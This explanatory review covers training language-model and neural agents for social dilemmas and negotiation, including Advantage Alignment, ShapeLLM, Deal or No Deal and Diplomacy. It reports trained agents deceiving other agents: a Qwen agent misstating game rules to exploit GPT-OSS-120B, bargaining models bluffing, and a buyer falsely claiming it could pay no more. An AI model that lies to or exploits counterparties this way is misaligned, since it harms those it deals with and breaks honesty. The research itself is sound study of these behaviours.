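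The models were small ones from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights called an adapter. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before their scores collapsed, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and learned to play greedily without first improving on greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

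The models' initial cooperation may not reflect a general tendency. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), all the recent models tested almost always defected in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, though some cooperated when they learned that the other player was similar to them. *Coopshift* (2026) reports that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, amplifies a "memory curse", in which models cooperate less when they can see more past rounds. Cooperation can therefore decline even without training on social dilemmas.

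Developers also have a commercial reason to train selfish negotiators. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model learned to bargain through reinforcement learning, with its own economic gains as the reward. In test negotiations it had not trained on, its gains were more than double those of much larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort.

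### Unconditional cooperation

Summing the players' rewards is the simplest remedy, and it works as long as both players had the same training. In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues' agents trained on summed rewards earned 49.9 points each against each other, almost the maximum. Against a greedy agent, they earned only 17.5 points, while the greedy agent earned 50.6.

The rules alone do not explain such a low score. Against a greedy agent, an honest cooperator that asked for all 10 coins whenever it held the winning hand would receive 5 coins in those rounds and average 25 overall. The cooperative agents averaged 17.5, so they received at most 3.5 coins on average in those rounds. They presumably asked for fewer than 10, perhaps because the greedy agent's messages persuaded them.

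Other kinds of training can have the same weakness. *You Only Align Once* (2026) fine-tunes "seed agents" meant to spread cooperation through a group by persuasion. The training examples come from a stronger model, Kimi-K2, playing a social dilemma called the Red-Black Game. The paper keeps examples in which the model cooperates and gives a principled reason for it, regardless of what the opponent did. A model that imitates these examples learns to argue for cooperation but has no examples of withdrawing cooperation from a defector.

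*Social Priors* (2026) compares models trained to be prosocial or antisocial in a trust game, where each model has $10 and decides how much to send to another player. After three exchanges in which the other player exploited them, both kinds sent nothing. After ten such exchanges, the antisocial models still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial ones sent $4.30 on average.

### Results with Advantage Alignment

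Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment in eight runs for each game. In half of the training games, on average, the agent's co-player came from a buffer of its past versions, because an agent that always plays against its latest version may forget how to handle earlier ones. The adapters are small, so storing many versions takes little space.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with constant cooperators. Against constant defectors, they lost the first round and then defected. The table gives the average points per round in the other two games, with the first-named agent's score first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperative and greedy agents follow fixed rules, and the score for two cooperators is calculated from those rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperative agents were trained on summed rewards and the greedy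 ones with multi-agent GRPO.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperative with cooperative | 127.5, 127.5 | 49.9, 49.9 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

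The Trust-and-Split scores show why this policy encourages cooperation. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, a greedy agent earns 30.0, a cooperative agent earns 37.1, and another Advantage Alignment agent earns 41.6. Greed therefore earns the least of the three, whereas it earns 50.6 against an unconditional cooperator. Against a greedy agent, an Advantage Alignment agent earns 26.2, only slightly less than the 27.5 another greedy agent would earn.

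The averages include failed runs. Two of the eight runs in each splitting game ended in greed, and one run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. If the two failed runs in Trust-and-Split earned 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, which is close to full cooperation. The failures may have had a technical cause, because in those runs the probabilities used to generate text stopped matching those in the training calculation. The updates then became unreliable, and the models often stopped following the required format.

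Advantage Alignment agents exploit unconditional cooperators to some extent, but how much is uncertain. In Trust-and-Split, if the two failed runs behaved like ordinary greedy agents, the agents from the other six scored about 43 and their cooperative partners about 44, so the failed runs alone could explain the gap between the agents' and partners' scores. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation leaves the successful agents about 17 points ahead, 131 to 114, so at least in that game they seem to take advantage of partners that never retaliate.

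The team also instructed an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, explaining exactly what counted as cooperating and defecting. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the two splitting games. A larger model might follow the same instructions better.

### Training an agent to exploit a fixed opponent

A greedy agent trained against copies of itself has had no chance to look for a particular opponent's weaknesses. Piche and colleagues therefore trained new Qwen agents to maximize only their own reward against fixed opponents. One opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, run at low reasoning effort.

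After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B in Trust-and-Split, and the gap kept widening. The agent sometimes misstated the rules. For instance, when it held scissors and the larger model held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In the paper's example, it worked through the arithmetic but did not consider whether the claim was true. A similar experiment with GPT-5 nano also ended in exploitation, though the team ran it only once because of the cost.

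On average over eight runs, the new learner could not exploit an Advantage Alignment agent and learned to cooperate instead. This test gives stronger evidence of robustness against exploitation than a game with a constant defector does, because the learner could search for weaknesses.

The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is uneven, however. The Advantage Alignment agents had trained extensively on this game, while GPT-OSS-120B had not and was using little reasoning. A model that checked the rules of rock-paper-scissors would have detected the lie. The experiment shows that a large model can be easy to deceive in an unfamiliar game, but not how it would perform after similar training.

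### What each part contributes

Piche and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and trained each version three times. The table shows the average reward when the resulting agents played among themselves.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without past agents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the shared-seed baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
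| Without the alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the alignment term mattered in all three games. Without it, the agents became greedy in every run, even though they still played against their past versions. Varied partners were enough in the mixed-pool result, but Google's pool contained random fixed strategies that forced the agents to adapt during a game, whereas past versions of a greedy agent are mostly greedy too.

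Past agents made a difference only in Split No-Comm. The shared-seed baseline mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and free conversation make returns vary widely. It made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma because that game has no random events, so all plays of it effectively share one seed.

The strength of the alignment term, β, also has to be chosen carefully. The team used 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split, in each case the smallest value that reliably led agents away from greed. If β is too large, the alignment term can outweigh the agent's own reward. Because the product of two negative numbers is positive, an agent can increase this term by doing badly itself and then hurting the co-player. Applying the method to a new game would require finding a suitable β by trial.

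### How far the result extends

The successful results all come from the Qwen-2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model produced malformed text. They used the settings that had worked for Qwen, so tuning might have solved the problem. Behaviour was also sensitive to the format in which the model had to state its moves.

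The evidence on unfamiliar partners is limited as well. In the tables above, two Advantage Alignment agents that played each other always came from the same training run. Agents from separate runs might have learned different conventions about when to forgive or how to describe their hands. The new learners adapted to Advantage Alignment agents, but they had a whole training run to do so. In practice, two companies' agents might negotiate only once.

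The method also needs the co-player's advantages, and therefore its rewards, but only during training. A company can meet this requirement by training copies of its own model against each other, as the team did, though the copies' rewards may not resemble those of a real customer or competitor. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) tries to remove the requirement with an agent that models its opponent and learns only from its own reward. The paper studies sequential social dilemmas, not language models.

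All the language-model experiments have two players. The closest evidence for larger groups comes from *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026), which trained ordinary neural networks in a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk. The simulation was not a social dilemma at its default settings, so the researchers made investment in climate protection 70 times as effective. They also adapted the Advantage Alignment formula by adding one alignment term for each co-player. Agents trained on summed rewards failed to find the best joint policy once there were more than two companies and two investors, probably because it became harder to tell whose actions had helped. Advantage Alignment kept total wealth high as the groups grew.

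Duque and colleagues also suggest why Advantage Alignment avoids defection early in training. Systems such as A2C learn to predict returns as they train, and the predictions tend to lag behind an improving policy. This makes the predictions too low, so the estimated advantages are positive on average, and the rule pushes agents to help one another much as summed rewards would. This cannot explain the language-model results, because with the shared-seed baseline the advantages within each group of games always add up to zero.

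### ShapeLLM: the same influence used selfishly

Advantage Alignment gives both agents a reason to repay good treatment. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) studies the case where only one language model takes the other's learning into account. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and SHAPER. Two copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model play five episodes of 20 rounds each. One copy, the naive learner, updates its weights after every episode, while the other, the shaper, updates only after all five and learns from the total reward.

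Gemma has no recurrent memory like SHAPER's, so ShapeLLM puts the information about the co-player into the prompt. The shaper's prompt contains the last round's moves and a count of each outcome since the first episode. Each move is a single letter, so the models cannot negotiate.

The table shows average rewards per round after training. In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

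| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner ended up with far less than the 1 point it could have secured by always defecting. The shaper caused this by sharply reducing its own cooperation, then holding it steady for a while so that the learner kept cooperating, and finally lowering it almost to zero. Extra information alone did not produce this result. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a similar count for the current episode, both still ended at 1.00.

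In chicken, the shaper went straight and its opponent learned to swerve. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, the shaper won almost every round. In the stag hunt, the same method helped both players. Two naive learners ended up hunting hare, the safe but poorer choice, in 90% of runs. With a shaper, the pair always learned to hunt stag together. The shaper was selfish in every game, but in the stag hunt its best outcome was also the best for its co-player.

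Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried to make shaping cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma by raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Both players then cooperated, and the naive learner earned 2.86. When the shaper instead received the sum of both players' payoffs, it cooperated at equilibrium while the naive learner defected.

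## Deal or No Deal: training and search for bargaining

In Split No-Comm, one of the games used to train language models, both players see all the item values and every negotiation ends in a deal. In Deal or No Deal, as in most real bargaining, players don't know what the other side wants and can walk away. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) made the game a standard test for negotiating agents.

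Two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a private value for each type of item, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each of them. Every type is worth something to at least one player, and at least one type is worth something to both. If the players fail to agree, both get 0.

Suppose the pool contains one book, two hats and three balls. The first player values a book at 4, a hat at 3 and a ball at 0. The second values them at 3, 2 and 1. If the first player takes the book and the balls, and the second takes the hats, each has 4 points. If the first then trades its three balls for one hat, it has 4 + 3 = 7 points and the second has 2 + 3 = 5, so both gain. The table compares these two divisions with two others. The Nash product is the product of the two scores. The Nash bargaining solution maximises it here because the disagreement point is zero.

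| First player takes | Scores | Total | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book and three balls | 4, 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Book and one hat | 7, 5 | 12 | 35 |
| Two hats | 6, 6 | 12 | 36 |
| Book and two hats | 10, 3 | 13 | 30 |

The last three divisions are all Pareto-optimal, so the players have opposed interests when choosing among them. The players have to learn something about each other's values to find any of these divisions, but a player who reveals what it wants most may have to give up more to get it.

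### Learning from human negotiators

Lewis and colleagues, then at Facebook, collected 5,808 negotiations between paid online workers, who could write whatever they liked. The workers reached a deal in 80% of the negotiations and averaged 6.0 points. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate these dialogues.

The team then tried two ways to make the network negotiate better. In reinforcement learning, it negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitation model and became more likely to send messages that led to a high score for itself. In planning, it drafted ten possible messages before each turn, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the highest average score.

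The network with both improvements averaged 8.3 points against the imitation model's 4.2, and the two reached a deal in 94% of negotiations. The results with people were quite different. In this table, a failed negotiation counts as 0 in the first two columns.

| Model | Model's score | Person's score | Negotiations ending in a deal | Model's score per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
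| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The model with both improvements got the best deals, but so many of its negotiations failed that it earned slightly less than the imitation model. Collective welfare fell from 10.5 to 8.8. Lewis and colleagues found that the model often repeated the same demand in different words. This worked on the imitation model, but people often preferred getting nothing to giving in. The model had never encountered this response from its training partner.

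Reinforcement learning also made the network's language less human. When both negotiators learned at the same time, their messages stopped resembling English dialogue, so Lewis and colleagues kept one of them fixed and returned to imitation training after every four reinforcement-learning updates. Even then, the network became slightly worse at predicting what people would write, though the researchers point out that this might reflect different bargaining choices rather than poorer language.

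The models also learned to bluff. In one negotiation, the pool held four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats were worth points to the model. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it offered to give up the books as well and kept both hats, for the maximum 10 points. The person got 6. No other division would have given the pair a higher total, so the bluff wasted no points here. Lewis and colleagues report many similar cases but not how often they occurred. Nobody had programmed the tactic, and most messages in the human data were honest.

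### When free communication helped

Agents that imitate people learn to bargain in human language. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested whether agents would develop a language themselves. In its version of the game, agents trained without human data and communicated through two channels. They could show each other proposed divisions, which became binding if the other side accepted, and they could send strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start of training. The symbols are an example of cheap talk, which *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes as communication that has no direct effect on the sender's reward, doesn't commit the sender to anything and may be false.

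The researchers also had to change how the game ended. With a fixed limit of ten turns, the agent making the last offer could wait and then demand almost everything, because the other agent would get nothing if it refused. A random limit of four to ten turns removed this advantage.

Selfish agents used the proposals but not the symbols. With both channels open, they achieved 87% of the highest possible total score. With only symbols they achieved 75%, about the same as the 77% they got without any communication. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol. Prosocial agents, which were each rewarded with the sum of both agents' scores, achieved 99% with symbols alone. One agent learned to describe its values and the other to work out the best division. A separate network could identify the first agent's value for an item from the messages 81% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

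Cheap talk therefore helped when the agents had a common goal, but the gain was modest because prosocial agents already achieved 95% without communicating. An agent that takes every item it values can produce a high total if its partner accepts the split.

This generosity was easy to exploit. Cao and colleagues trained a selfish agent in a community of ten partners, half of them prosocial. When the agents could communicate only through symbols, the selfish agent got almost everything it valued in its games with the prosocial partners. When agents communicated through proposals, name tags helped selfish agents recognise which partners they could exploit. In a community with only one prosocial partner, tags raised a selfish first mover's score against that partner from 81% to 96% of its maximum.

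Cao and colleagues suspect that selfish agents might learn to communicate honestly if they met repeatedly and could punish lies. The language models in Trust-and-Split told the truth about their hands over ten rounds, even after training had made them greedy. But they had learned to use language before they played the game, so their honesty does not show that repetition would be enough for agents that start with meaningless symbols.

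### Guessing the other side's values

Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, returned to a version of Deal or No Deal with proposals only and trained their agent without human data. The agent searches ahead before each offer, as chess and Go programs do. A Go program has access to the whole board, but a negotiating agent must search without knowing its co-player's values or policy.

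The Generative Best Response method trains an agent against a fixed collection of opponents. It uses three neural networks: a policy network that suggests promising moves, a value network that predicts how a negotiation will end, and a generative network that estimates the co-player's hidden values from the offers so far.

Before each move, the agent simulates the rest of the negotiation 300 times. Each simulation begins with values guessed by the generative network. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to choose an opponent policy that fits the offers it has seen. Suppose two policies were equally likely at the start and, given the guessed values, one would have made the latest offer with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.2. The first policy now has a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

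The simulated opponent follows this policy. On its own turns, the agent picks the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × p × √N/(n + 1),

where p is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through this situation, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that look promising but that the agent has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new situation, the value network estimates the outcome, and the agent updates the averages for all the moves that led there. After 300 simulations, it plays the move it tried most often.

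After the game, its record becomes training data. The generative network learns from the co-player's true values, the value network from the final score, and the policy network from how often the search tried each move. The improved networks make later searches more accurate.

Li and colleagues tested the search separately against three fixed opponents. Agents that searched reached high scores after far fewer games than DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method without search. Against the strongest opponent, DQN had not caught up after 20,000 games. At first, the generative network helped no more than random guesses about the co-player's values, but it eventually did about as well as an exact calculation.

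### A growing pool of opponents

The quality of a best response depends on the opponents it trains against. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), builds a pool of opponents. It starts with one random policy per player and adds a new best response for each player in every training round.

Suppose each player already has three policies. The program has simulated all nine pairings and recorded both players' average scores in a table. A rule called a meta-strategy solver turns this table into a mixture, which sets how often each policy appears as a training opponent. Generative Best Response then trains a new policy for each player for 10,000 games against opponents from the mixture. The two new policies bring the number of pairings to sixteen. The program plays 200 games for each of the seven new pairings,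 calculates a new mixture, and starts the next round.

The choice of mixture affects what the next agent learns. Li and colleagues introduced solvers based on the Nash bargaining solution, which favour pairings that benefit both players. If x stands for the probabilities of the different pairings, the solver maximises

log(u₁(x) − d₁) + log(u₂(x) − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' average scores and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs. The same x maximises the Nash product, because a logarithm rises whenever the number inside it rises.

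Taking the logarithm of the Nash product makes the best mixture easier to find. Suppose that both players average 2 points in one pairing and 6 in another. If the better pairing has probability x, each player averages 2 + 4x and the Nash product is (2 + 4x)². The product curves upwards, rising from 4 at x = 0 to 16 at x = 0.5 and 36 at x = 1. The usual guarantees that gradient ascent will reach the maximum require a curve that bends downwards. The logarithm of the product does bend downwards, rising from 1.39 to 2.77 and then to 3.58 at the same values of x.

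Each step moves x in the direction that raises the sum of the logarithms fastest, then adjusts the probabilities so they still add up to one. An extra point for a player who has gained g points adds about 1/g to the sum, so if one player has gained 10 points and the other 3, a point for the poorer player adds more than three times as much. Li and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches the best mixture if every pairing gives both players more than their disagreement payoffs. The proof doesn't cover mixtures in which each player draws its policy independently.

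They tested these solvers in Colored Trails, a game in which three players trade coloured chips to move across a board. The version of the Nash solver that chooses whole pairings brought the agents closest to Pareto-optimal outcomes, and Nash-based solvers took five of the top six places. The agents used ordinary reinforcement learning without search, so the improvement came from the choice of training opponents.

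But a new policy trained only for its own score may exploit generous opponents, however fairly those opponents treat each other. Li and colleagues therefore also varied what the search tries to maximise. In some agents it is the agent's own score, and in others it is the total score, the Nash product, or the agent's own score with a penalty for inequality.

### The study with people

The team trained over 100 agents with different mixtures and search objectives and chose five to play against people. One was a DQN agent trained by self-play without search. Comp1 and Comp2 were the most competitive PSRO agents, Coop did best on total score and Nash product, and Fair produced the smallest differences between the players' scores.

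None of the five agents had trained against a Nash bargaining mixture. Coop trained against opponents drawn uniformly from the whole pool. Comp1, Comp2 and Fair trained against mixtures that were as even as an equilibrium condition allowed. Coop and Fair used the Nash product in their search objective, so the good results for Nash mixtures in Colored Trails can't explain how these two agents performed with people.

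Of the study's 346 participants, 217 played other people and 129 played the agents. Each person played five games against five different opponents and earned 10 cents per point. The table shows average scores from 483 games between people and 547 between people and agents. The Nash bargaining score is the product of the two averages.

| Opponent | Person's score | Opponent's score | Collective welfare | Nash bargaining score |
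|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5.86 | 6.50 | 12.36 | 38.1 |
| Comp1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 10.63 | 28.1 |
| Comp2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 11.54 | 33.1 |
| Coop | 6.71 | 6.17 | 12.88 | 41.4 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 13.37 | 44.2 |
| Another person | 6.93 | 6.93 | 13.86 | 48.0 |

Fair came closest to the result that people achieved with each other, and the remaining difference in welfare could be due to chance. It did this with partners unlike any in its training. Coop had a higher Nash bargaining score than Fair when each played copies of itself (44.5 compared with 42.6), but it did worse with people. Li and colleagues suggest that Coop may have become too used to conventions the agents learned among themselves.

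The comparison slightly favors the agents because the team excluded games that ran out of time, about 15% of those with agents and 6% of those between people. Counting these games as failures would have lowered the agents' scores more than those of human pairs. Each game had a two-minute limit, and the agents waited about ten seconds before each move to appear human.

Fair also gave a lot away. People earned more with it than with each other, while Fair earned less than either DQN or Coop.

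### Which agent would an owner choose?

The five agents also played one another. We can use those results to work out what happens when two owners each choose an agent to negotiate for them. The table shows the choice between Fair and Comp2.

| | Co-player sends Fair | Co-player sends Comp2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player sends Fair | 6.52, 6.52 | 4.19, 6.86 |
| Player sends Comp2 | 6.86, 4.19 | 5.04, 5.04 |

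This is a prisoner's dilemma. Comp2 is the best response to either choice, although both owners would do better if both sent Fair. The same is true of Comp1. With DQN the choice resembles chicken, since Fair earns 5.47 against DQN, more than the 4.85 that DQN earns against its own copy. Two DQN agents seem to interfere with each other so much that giving in earns more.

Fair therefore achieves high collective welfare and works well with strangers, but it can be exploited. Each negotiation in this study was a single encounter, so an owner who sent Comp2 did not risk later retaliation.

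### What each objective rewards

The rules of Deal or No Deal don't specify what an agent should maximise. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) turns the game into a cooperative, semi-competitive or zero-sum test for language models by changing little besides the objective. Each common objective has its own weakness.

An agent that maximises its own score benefits from bluffing and holding out, as long as the other side eventually gives in. In the example at the start of this section, the first player gets its full 10 points if the second settles for the three balls. Lewis and colleagues' model did well this way against a compliant partner, but lost many deals with people. Their most aggressive model had the highest score per completed deal of the four, so reporting only that measure would hide the lost deals.

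A high agreement rate doesn't require bargaining skill. A player that accepts any first offer always reaches a deal, even one that gives it nothing, so the agreement rate is useful only alongside the scores.

An agent that maximises the total score would choose the division worth 10 and 3, because the total is highest when each item goes to whoever values it more. The second player can therefore gain by lying. If it claims to value the book at 5 and a hat at 1, its stated values still add up to 10, but it seems to value the book more than the first player does. It then gets the book and the balls, which raises its true score from 3 to 6 and lowers the true total from 13 to 12.

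The Nash product favours the equal division in this example, and it is zero if either player gains nothing. But it depends on the disagreement point, which the game sets at zero for both players. A real negotiator can pretend to have another offer. In the earlier example with ten coins, a player who falsely but convincingly claimed the fallback of four would get seven coins instead of five.

The product can also hide unequal deals when researchers calculate it from averages. If two players take turns getting 10 points while the other gets 3, each averages 6.5 and the product of the averages is 42.25, although the product for each deal is only 30. Two players who always get 6 points each would have a lower Nash bargaining score, 36, even though each of their deals is fairer.

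A penalty for inequality has the opposite fault, because it can favour 4 points each over 7 and 5, even though both players get more from 7 and 5. An agent's search objective also doesn't determine how it behaves. Comp1's search penalised inequality, but Comp1 was one of the most competitive agents and produced the lowest collective welfare with people.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

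Current language models can haggle in fluent English, so training now concentrates on getting them better deals. This is harder than training them to solve mathematics problems. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which uses GRPO as Piche and colleagues did, gives three reasons: the conversation keeps getting longer, the opponent's behaviour can change, and a correctly formatted deal may still be a bad one.

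Much of this work rewards the agent's own gains and keeps the other side fixed, as Lewis and colleagues did. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in six negotiation games against a fixed copy of itself. In one game, the players divide a sum of money, and the agent's reward is its share divided by half the total. An equal split therefore earns 1, and taking everything earns 2.

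*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* follows a buyer's behaviour in detail as it learns. The buyer has a secret budget B, the seller has a secret cost C, and a deal at price P earns the buyer

(B − P)/|B − C|.

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, the buyer gets a reward of 15/20 = 0.75 for a price of $35. The reward is 0 for walking away and −1 for offering more than the budget. The seller is an untrained copy of the same 30-billion-parameter model, and the program prevents it from selling below cost.

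The untrained buyer usually opened close to its budget. During the first 12 rounds of training it learned to open much lower, and its gains rose. By round 20 its offers were so low that many negotiations ended without a deal. It then raised its opening offers until sellers resumed negotiating. From round 30 it lowered them again, but kept the conversation going longer and still closed about 90% of the possible deals.

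In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product. It opened at $10, moved up to $30, falsely claimed it could go no higher, and got the product at that price. As in Lewis and colleagues' experiment, the reward depended only on the outcome, so there was no penalty for misleading the other side.

Against the usual seller, the trained buyer earned 0.77 on average, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. Both closed about 92% of the possible deals, so the trained buyer's advantage came from lower prices. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer closed only 75%, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. A deal creates the same combined gain at any price between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget, so the trained buyer's better prices did not raise collective welfare, and its additional lost deals most likely lowered it.

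The size of the trained buyer's lead over GPT-5.4 in that test is uncertain. The paper reports 0.41 as both the average reward and the share of the gains per completed deal, but these cannot be equal if a quarter of the negotiations earned nothing. The buyer would still be well ahead whichever figure is correct.

The trained buyer also did better than the other models against sellers told to beg, insult or refuse to budge. The paper attributes the other models' poor results with the begging seller partly to misplaced empathy, but GPT-5.4's reward fell only from 0.40 to 0.38, while the trained buyer's fell from 0.77 to 0.70. With the stubborn seller, the trained buyer earned 0.12 and GPT-5.4 earned nothing.

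When a buyer and seller haggle only over price, every dollar the buyer saves comes from the seller, so there are none of the mutually beneficial trades that make Deal or No Deal interesting. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) uses a broader objective. Two copies of a language model with different personas discuss a problem, and another model scores their final answer from 0 to 5. They get 0 if they fail to agree.

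This rewards agents for reaching an agreement the judge likes, so they may learn to write persuasive answers or give in quickly instead of resolving the disagreement.

Sellers can train too. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trains sellers built on small models. The trained buyer's methods worked best against a seller that had never learned to resist them. If both sides learned to hold out, both could do worse, like two copies of Comp2, which earned 5.04 points each, compared with 6.52 each for two copies of Fair.

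## Diplomacy: self-play kept close to human behaviour

In Deal or No Deal, two players negotiate a single deal. The board game Diplomacy has seven players, who make deals in private over many turns, and no rule forces them to keep their word.

The board is a map of Europe with 75 regions, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Each turn, players first talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across the sea. Units of equal strength block each other, so a player usually needs someone else's support to advance. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it is meant to support.

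Most games end without an outright winner. Under the scoring rule that most researchers use, each player then gets a share of the points in proportion to the square of its number of centres. If five survivors hold 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, the squares add to 250 and the leader gets 100/250, or 40%. The shares always add to 100%, so collective welfare is the same in every game, and two allies gain at the expense of the other five players. Researchers instead compare an agent's average share with one seventh, or 14.3%, the average it would get against equally strong players.

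### DORA: superhuman with two players, average with seven

Much of the research uses "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk and must coordinate through their moves alone. Even this version is difficult for a computer, because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play to train an agent called DORA, without any human games.

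DORA uses one neural network to propose promising actions and another to estimate each player's final score. On every turn, it lists a few actions for each player and calculates an approximate equilibrium among them. It chooses its own action from this equilibrium, and both networks then learn from the result. To find good actions that the first network never proposes, DORA also takes actions that already look good and changes the orders of a few neighbouring units. It adds the best variation to the list if it improves the expected score.

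DORA played 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. The humans could practise against it beforehand as often as they liked. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria, and its average score over both sides was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. Self-play should work well in this game because it is zero-sum, but DORA had only approximated an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent specifically to beat DORA, and that agent scored 90.5% against it.

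The seven-player results depended heavily on the other players. In the table, one agent plays six copies of another. DipNet imitates human games, and SearchBot adds search to networks trained on human games.

| Single agent | Six co-players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
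| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA did better than average against DipNet, but less than half as well as SearchBot did. Poor play alone does not explain its lower score, because a lone SearchBot got almost nothing among six DORA agents. The last two rows are the best evidence for incompatible conventions, because both agents were trained with the same method and differed only in their random seed. If one group of agents always attacks from the north with support from the south, and another does the reverse, an outsider's support orders will not match the group's moves.

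Bakhtin and colleagues also ran the same kind of training starting from networks trained on human games. Their best version kept proposing human-like actions throughout training and updated only its estimates of the score. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but 3.2% against six DORA agents. Starting from human play had led it to conventions that worked with human-like partners but not with DORA agents.

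### A penalty for departing from human play

An agent could avoid strange conventions by imitating people, but it would then copy their mistakes too. If it starts from imitation and continues with ordinary self-play, it gradually drifts away from human behaviour. piKL, which Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the imitation model as a fixed reference, or anchor. Each player i looks for the policy π that maximises

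u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ),

where u(π) is the player's expected score given the others' policies, τ is the anchor, and D is the distance between the two, again measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. The best policy then chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the expected score from that action. Because Q depends on what the others do, piKL calculates all the players' policies together, adjusting them repeatedly until they settle.

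Suppose a player can support an ally, for an expected score of 0.20, or attack it, for 0.25. The table shows how often piKL attacks when people in this position attack 10% of the time and when they attack 0.1% of the time.

| λ | If people attack 10% of the time | If people attack 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 94.3% | 12.9% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

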